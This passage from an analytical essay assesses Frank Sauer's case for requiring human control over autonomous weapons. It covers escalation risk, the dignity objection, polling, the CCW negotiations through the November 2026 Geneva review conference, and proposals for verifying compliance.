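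Burgess Laird, who contributed to the wargame report, describes how this might happen in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). In his scenario, set around 2030, NATO is trying to expel a Russian invasion force from the Baltic states, and its swarms attack air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad. NATO considers this an ordinary step in a conventional campaign, but Moscow sees it as the start of an attack on the networks its nuclear forces rely on, and considers using nuclear weapons while it still can. If Russia eased its attacks to signal restraint, weapons programmed to exploit every opportunity might respond by attacking harder.

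Human control would help with that last problem, but not with most of the scenario. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green distinguish accidental escalation, where a state does something it did not intend, from inadvertent escalation, where it acts intentionally but unknowingly crosses a rival's red line. If a swarm opens fire because of a sun glint, the escalation is accidental, and a person who had to approve the attack might prevent it. The attack on Kaliningrad, however, is intentional, and Moscow would be just as alarmed if a NATO officer had approved every target. Sea Hunter, too, threatens submarines by finding and following them, and Sauer's article does not propose regulating those steps of the targeting cycle. Entanglement is a serious danger, but it gives only limited support to a rule about who selects and engages targets. Limits on what weapons may attack, or where they may operate,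 would address it more directly.

Some governments may also want the danger. For *Out of the Loop* (2025), Schwartz and Horowitz had members of the British parliament and public read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia made different threats to keep NATO out. All three of the study's samples gave some, though inconsistent, evidence that a nuclear threat was more credible or effective if a machine would carry it out. A leader can thus gain from giving up control. Sauer says that almost nobody proposes to automate nuclear launches, and Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend it, but their result weakens his assumption that the great powers have a common interest in keeping people in charge.

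### Is killing by algorithm an affront to dignity?

Sauer's ethical argument is that autonomous weapons violate human dignity by treating people as objects. When software selects a person to kill, it reduces that person to a data point, and nobody makes a conscious decision about that death. Soldiers have dignity as well as civilians, so a weapon that never hit a civilian and never broke the law would still wrong the soldiers it killed. Sauer adds that a society whose soldiers no longer carry the burden of killing may lose respect for human life. The argument draws on *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons: Put Human Dignity First* (2019), which he wrote with Rosert.

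For legal support, Sauer turns to Germany, whose constitution declares human dignity inviolable. In 2006 the Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The court held that the state may not use the passengers as mere instruments, even for a worthy purpose. The ruling shows that a court can apply dignity as a strict limit, however many lives are at stake. But the law left the decision to humans, so human involvement did not make the killing acceptable. The court also objected only to killing people who had no part in the crime, not to killing the hijackers. An enemy soldier is not a criminal, but he takes part in the fighting, so his position differs from the passengers'.

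The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that autonomous weapons could kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do. Soldiers commit some atrocities out of fear, exhaustion or revenge, which machines do not feel. A machine also does not need to protect itself, so it can wait until it is sure of its target. If such machines did kill fewer civilians, a rule requiring human control would lead to more civilian deaths. Sauer replies that the technology cannot yet distinguish civilians from soldiers well enough, though it may eventually, and that dignity is at stake in any case. His first reply is a fair argument against deploying the weapons now, since the advantage Arkin describes depends on reliable identification. On dignity, Sauer does not explain why the manner of a combatant's death would matter more than the lives of a hundred civilians whom a machine would spare and tired soldiers would kill.

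Other critics question the concept of dignity itself. Deane-Peter Baker calls the dignity objection awkward because the word has several meanings and no agreed definition. Sauer's comparison with proportionality answers this criticism. Amanda Sharkey's doubt that the dignity objection applies only to autonomous weapons is harder to answer. An artillery crew firing at map coordinates does not recognise its victims as individuals, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. Sauer could reply that the gunners at least decided to use violence at that place and time, but a commander who releases an autonomous weapon over an area has made a similar decision. Sauer therefore needs to explain how specific a decision to kill must be, or his argument will condemn much of modern warfare. The argument may also apply to strikes that a person approves from a computer-generated list, such as those in Gaza.

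Sauer's exception for the frigate under mass attack applies only if nobody has weighed lives against each other and deliberately chosen to kill by algorithm. The wrong then seems to lie in aiming at people, not in every death a machine causes. That position is coherent and fits a ban on anti-personnel weapons better than a general objection to algorithms that kill. It is less clear why a ship's crew may rely on the exception but a platoon about to be overrun may not.

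### Has Sauer weighed the risks or only listed them?

Sauer concludes that the long-term risks "far outweigh" the short-term military gains, but he gives no probabilities and no common measure for comparing a lost battle with an accidental war. Nobody could calculate the probabilities reliably, because large autonomous forces have never fought each other. Even a small chance of nuclear war could justify giving up considerable military advantages. But to make that case, Sauer would have to show how much requiring human control reduces that chance, and this is the weakest point in the nuclear part of his argument.

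The benefits may also be larger than "short-term" implies. *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, calls fully autonomous weapons necessary for an American defence of the island because communications there could become impossible. If such weapons deterred an invasion, they would prevent a war. Sauer mostly compares human control with "unshackled" autonomy, which few governments openly defend. The American position, which accepts autonomy within existing law and under military supervision, is a closer alternative to his own, but he does not compare the two in detail.

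Sauer's case is stronger when it considers all countries together. Autonomous weapons give a country an advantage in speed only until its rivals have them too. After that, both sides still risk their machines fighting by accident, so both would be safer with a rule that both obeyed. Some benefits would remain, such as keeping soldiers out of danger and shooting down incoming missiles, and Sauer would allow autonomous missile defence. This argument supports mutual limits on autonomous attack, particularly where rival forces operate close together, but it does not show that one country would be better off giving up the weapons while its rivals kept them.

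## Why did Sauer think regulation feasible, and what has happened since?

Limits that all sides obey are possible only if the states with the strongest armed forces accept them. Sauer had some hope because these states already recognised the danger. He interpreted the American directive on autonomy in weapons as an attempt to use the technology without inviting its risks, and compared this to squaring the circle. He also cited the Chinese phrase "battlefield singularity", which refers to a point when war becomes too fast for human thought.

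The phrase is weak evidence of Chinese policy, since it comes from military thinkers. A general who expects combat to become too fast for human thought may also conclude that his army needs faster machines. Better evidence of a common interest came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But this required little of them, because neither government was planning to give that decision to a machine.

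Sauer's second reason is that great powers have already limited nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which he argues they would never have done if they were indifferent to risks they share. But governments often acted only after a disaster or a narrow escape. The 1925 ban on using poison gas followed the First World War, and the main American and Soviet nuclear agreements followed the Cuban missile crisis. Sauer wants governments to act earlier this time. The 1972 convention on biological weapons is a more encouraging precedent, because the great powers gave up a whole class of weapons without such a shock. But the United States had already decided that those weapons had little military use, and it does not take that view of autonomy.

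### Does the public object?

Sauer hoped voters could create the political will that presidents lacked. Polls for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots found that opposition to autonomous weapons across the countries surveyed rose from 56 per cent in 2016 to 61 per cent in 2018. In 2018 it was 52 per cent in the United States, 59 per cent in China and 60 per cent in Russia. A European poll published in 2019 found opposition ranging from 60 per cent in Finland to 81 per cent in Ireland. According to Sauer, people object mainly because they think delegating life-and-death decisions to machines crosses a moral line, and they worry less about law or escalation. He therefore expected the dignity argument to work well in campaigns. Amanda Sharkey, who doubts the argument, agreed that it "evokes a strong visceral response".

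In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz tested whether Americans would still object to autonomous weapons if the weapons protected their own soldiers, which a general question about killer robots does not show. Support for using the weapons rose when they would protect American forces, and support for developing them rose when other countries or armed groups were doing so. A government would use these arguments to defend such weapons.

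A later experiment by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka, *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), bears more directly on Sauer's explanation. The American respondents' attitudes depended strongly on whether they believed that autonomous weapons made more errors than weapons operated by humans. The experiment found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity made people more likely to object. People may sincerely give pollsters a moral reason for objecting and still change their minds if the machines prove more accurate. Both studies surveyed only Americans, so they provide little evidence about opinion in Ireland or China. But they suggest that public opposition in the United States, the country whose consent matters most, could shrink in a war or as the technology improves.

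Public pressure is also least likely to work in the countries where Sauer most needs it, because the Russian and Chinese governments can ignore a 60 per cent majority more easily than the Irish government can. Political will has grown since 2020, when about thirty countries wanted to negotiate a treaty immediately. By the middle of the review conference in November 2026, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. It is hard to tell how much voters contributed to this growth, and because the forum decides by consensus, one opponent can still block the instrument.

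### Sauer's three steps

Under Sauer's plan for Geneva, the parties would first agree to describe autonomy by the functions a machine performs, and would affirm that humans must keep control of weapons. He thought consensus on this was achievable because the 2019 guiding principles already kept responsibility with humans. He cared less about the exact phrase and would accept "meaningful human control" or "some other formulation".

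Since no single standard of control fits every weapon, the parties would then share best practices and together examine particular systems in particular situations, with input from lawyers, ethicists and soldiers. Sauer thought the expert group was "uniquely suited" to this work. Smaller bodies had already begun similar efforts, including a commission on the Future Combat Air System, a Franco-German project for a new generation of combat aircraft.

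Finally, the parties would use what they had learned to write a scheme of control that varies with the weapon, its surroundings, its targets and the mission length. The scheme would set minimum standards for control by design, and it would set levels of supervision and crew procedures for control in use.

The plan relies on gradual agreement. A diplomat who rejects a general duty of control might still accept that a tank gunner in a city needs to see the target, and enough such judgments could add up to a norm. But the steps include no way to turn that norm into law for a state that understands it and does not want to be bound. Sauer recognized this limit. He expected "a marathon, not a sprint", thought that even the completed steps would probably yield only soft law, and considered a complete breakdown of the talks possible. Even then, the CCW would have served as a "norm incubator", and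 another forum might take over its work, though in 2020 he thought it too early to say which.

### The talks from 2021 to September 2026

Sauer expected the review conference of December 2021 to press governments to produce results. The conference told the expert group to continue its talks and "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). The group could take the CCW's existing protocols as an example.

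The presidents named in Sauer's forecast do not fully explain the lack of progress. Joe Biden's administration, in office from January 2021 to January 2025, also preferred voluntary rules. In February 2023 it launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. This was soft law of the kind Sauer had predicted, although it came from Washington instead of the CCW.

In November 2023 the parties gave the group the more specific task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Dutch representative called this mandate "a carefully crafted formula" in Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing for diplomats. The wording left open whether the instrument would be a treaty, so supporters of a treaty could still hope for one and opponents could join the work without accepting that outcome.

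Meanwhile, votes in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, showed how isolated the opponents were. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons and three voted against. The following autumn, 156 states supported another resolution, which, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), called on the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation". The Assembly could have begun its own negotiations, but its members sent the matter back to the CCW, where Russia could block it.

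The group's chair circulated a first draft on 26 November 2024, and Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists revisions from March, May and September 2025. That September, forty-two states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than seventy such states. Sixty-six of them were parties to the CCW, slightly more than half of its membership.

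Winning over the remaining states meant removing text they disliked. At the March 2026 session, Belgium warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree", according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF). The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the text as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty, and reported that campaigners were already accusing leading countries of stalling.

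The report largely completes Sauer's first step. It characterises the weapons by their functions and refers to "control and human judgment", although governments disagree about whether the phrase adds anything to existing law. The third step is partly done, since the drafts described control through limits on targets, area and duration. There is less evidence of joint case studies. The chair wrote a background paper on human control and the critical functions, but delegations mainly produced a general text, which they argued over word by word. If they had first worked out together how much control a Harpy needs, they might have discovered their disagreements earlier. Doing so might also have made agreement harder, because a general phrase lets each government assume that its own weapons comply.

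### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The review conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 had to decide what to do with the report. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year, but in March the group's chair had said that this deadline would realistically be missed, as Le Poidevin reported for Reuters. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to negotiate a treaty within a year, and about a dozen states supported that timetable. A clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

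Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. It also kept out observers, including the European Union, so the delegates continued in informal talks. The United States, whose defence department had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command the month before, proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico, Stanciuc reports, that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany favoured an "international instrument" over a binding protocol.

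The most detailed account of what followed is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), by Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. Løvold reports that by Thursday evening delegations had put all the operative parts of the majority's proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text. "Consider and formulate" had been added as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday afternoon a new draft used the term "framework protocol", which, by Løvold's account, nobody seemed to understand.

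During the night the treaty's supporters conceded first a framework protocol for a protocol, then a protocol for an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that would presumably be a protocol, and then that for an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the draft no longer specified whether anything would be binding, but it still included a mandate for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both were gone. Delegates in the corridors said that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

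An hour later the conference decided that states will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on these weapons under international humanitarian law, and that a group of governmental experts will report in 2028. The decision does not specify whether the instrument will be legally binding.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called this a "significant achievement" but admitted that the glass could be seen as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stop Killer Robots lamented a "watered-down mandate", and Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said the decision was "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

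The successive mandates give Nakamitsu some support, because each set a more definite task than the last. The group was to elaborate "possible measures" in 2021 and formulate elements of an instrument in 2023, and it is now to elaborate the instrument itself. But the campaigners are right about the main point, because the mandates are no closer to settling whether the result will bind anyone, which has divided the parties since the talks began. Russia accepted the verb "elaborate" in 2026, but it had already accepted the same verb in 2021.

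### Stay in Geneva or leave?

Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from these weapons must now pursue rules outside the CCW, and the convention's record supports him. The Guardian, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), observed that the convention had produced no new law regulating weapons in thirty years. The convention's last protocol, from 2003, deals mainly with clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

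Supporters of a treaty could set up their own conference, as Canada did for landmines, or go to the General Assembly. The Arms Trade Treaty took the second route. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a UN conference that required consensus. Within days its supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. The CCW has been the incubator that Sauer described, in that negotiators on autonomous weapons could likewise use what the expert group has written, and could go back to the stricter draft of December 2025.

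A treaty can also influence states that never join it. The United States did not join the mine ban but hardly used anti-personnel mines in the two decades after 1997. If a hundred countries outlawed machines that select and attack people, manufacturers would lose customers, and governments that used such machines would face more pressure to justify doing so.

The first argument for staying is that the United States, China and Russia would be missing from a treaty negotiated elsewhere. Sauer's strategic argument is about rival forces that fight at machine speed, and these three countries are the most likely to field them. A treaty between Austria, Brazil and New Zealand would not stop American and Chinese swarms from fighting each other. The Arms Trade Treaty had American support and a finished text when it went to the Assembly, whereas a treaty on autonomous weapons has neither. Other important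 military powers might also stay out, since many of them resisted binding rules in November.

Members would also risk being bound while their enemies are not. Several European countries have recently withdrawn from the landmine treaty because they fear Russia, which never joined it. Russia's neighbours are unlikely to give up another weapon under a treaty that does not bind Russia. The CCW, by contrast, could adopt a rule on autonomous weapons only if Russia found it acceptable, though Russia could still decline to join the protocol.

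Which forum is better depends on what the treaty is for. If the aim is to establish that machines must not choose which people to kill, a treaty without the great powers could achieve something, much as the mine ban did. It would do very little to prevent accidental war between those powers. Preventing such a war would require an agreement among the rivals, which might be easier to reach in direct talks about where and how their forces operate than in a conference of 128 states.

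Governments can also prepare a treaty elsewhere while they continue talks in Geneva, which could improve their position there. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their demands in the last hours of the November conference because, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico, they feared leaving empty-handed. They would have had less to fear if they had already planned another conference. The chair had warned in March of a breakaway treaty if the parties failed to agree, but no such process was ready in November, and Russia had little reason to give way.

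### How could anyone check compliance?

Wherever governments negotiate, even a rule about how people use weapons will be hard to check, because autonomy is invisible from the outside. Sauer's article raises this problem, but none of his three steps explains who would check compliance or how.

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, Sauer's later co-author, had already proposed that armed forces record each attack by a remotely operated weapon, including what the operator saw and ordered. The forces would keep the recording secret but deposit a cryptographic hash of it with an international body. A hash is a short string of characters, computed from a file, that changes if anyone alters the file. If another state later questioned an attack, the body could ask for the recording and check whether it matched the hash.

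This would let a government prove that a person had ordered an attack without publishing its military secrets in advance. It could also show how long the operator had looked at the target, and so expose approvals that took only a few seconds. But a matching hash proves only that nobody changed the recording afterwards. The recording could have been faked from the start, and a state could leave some attacks out.

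The system also checks armed forces' past actions rather than their weapons' capabilities, so a country could obey the rule in peacetime while keeping software ready to make its remotely operated drones autonomous when war begins. Rivals would suspect this and prepare similar software. Nuclear weapons inspectors have an easier task because a country cannot produce hundreds of missiles overnight.

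Governments have accepted treaties without strong verification before. The biological weapons convention, for example, has no inspectorate. But the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after joining, so this precedent is unlikely to reassure a government that already expects its rivals to cheat. Sauer could answer that most of humanitarian law also works without inspections, because investigators reconstruct an attack afterwards and courts can punish those responsible. That is a reasonable answer if the concern is algorithms killing people. It is much less reassuring if the concern is two fleets in a crisis, because an investigation would begin only after their weapons had opened fire.
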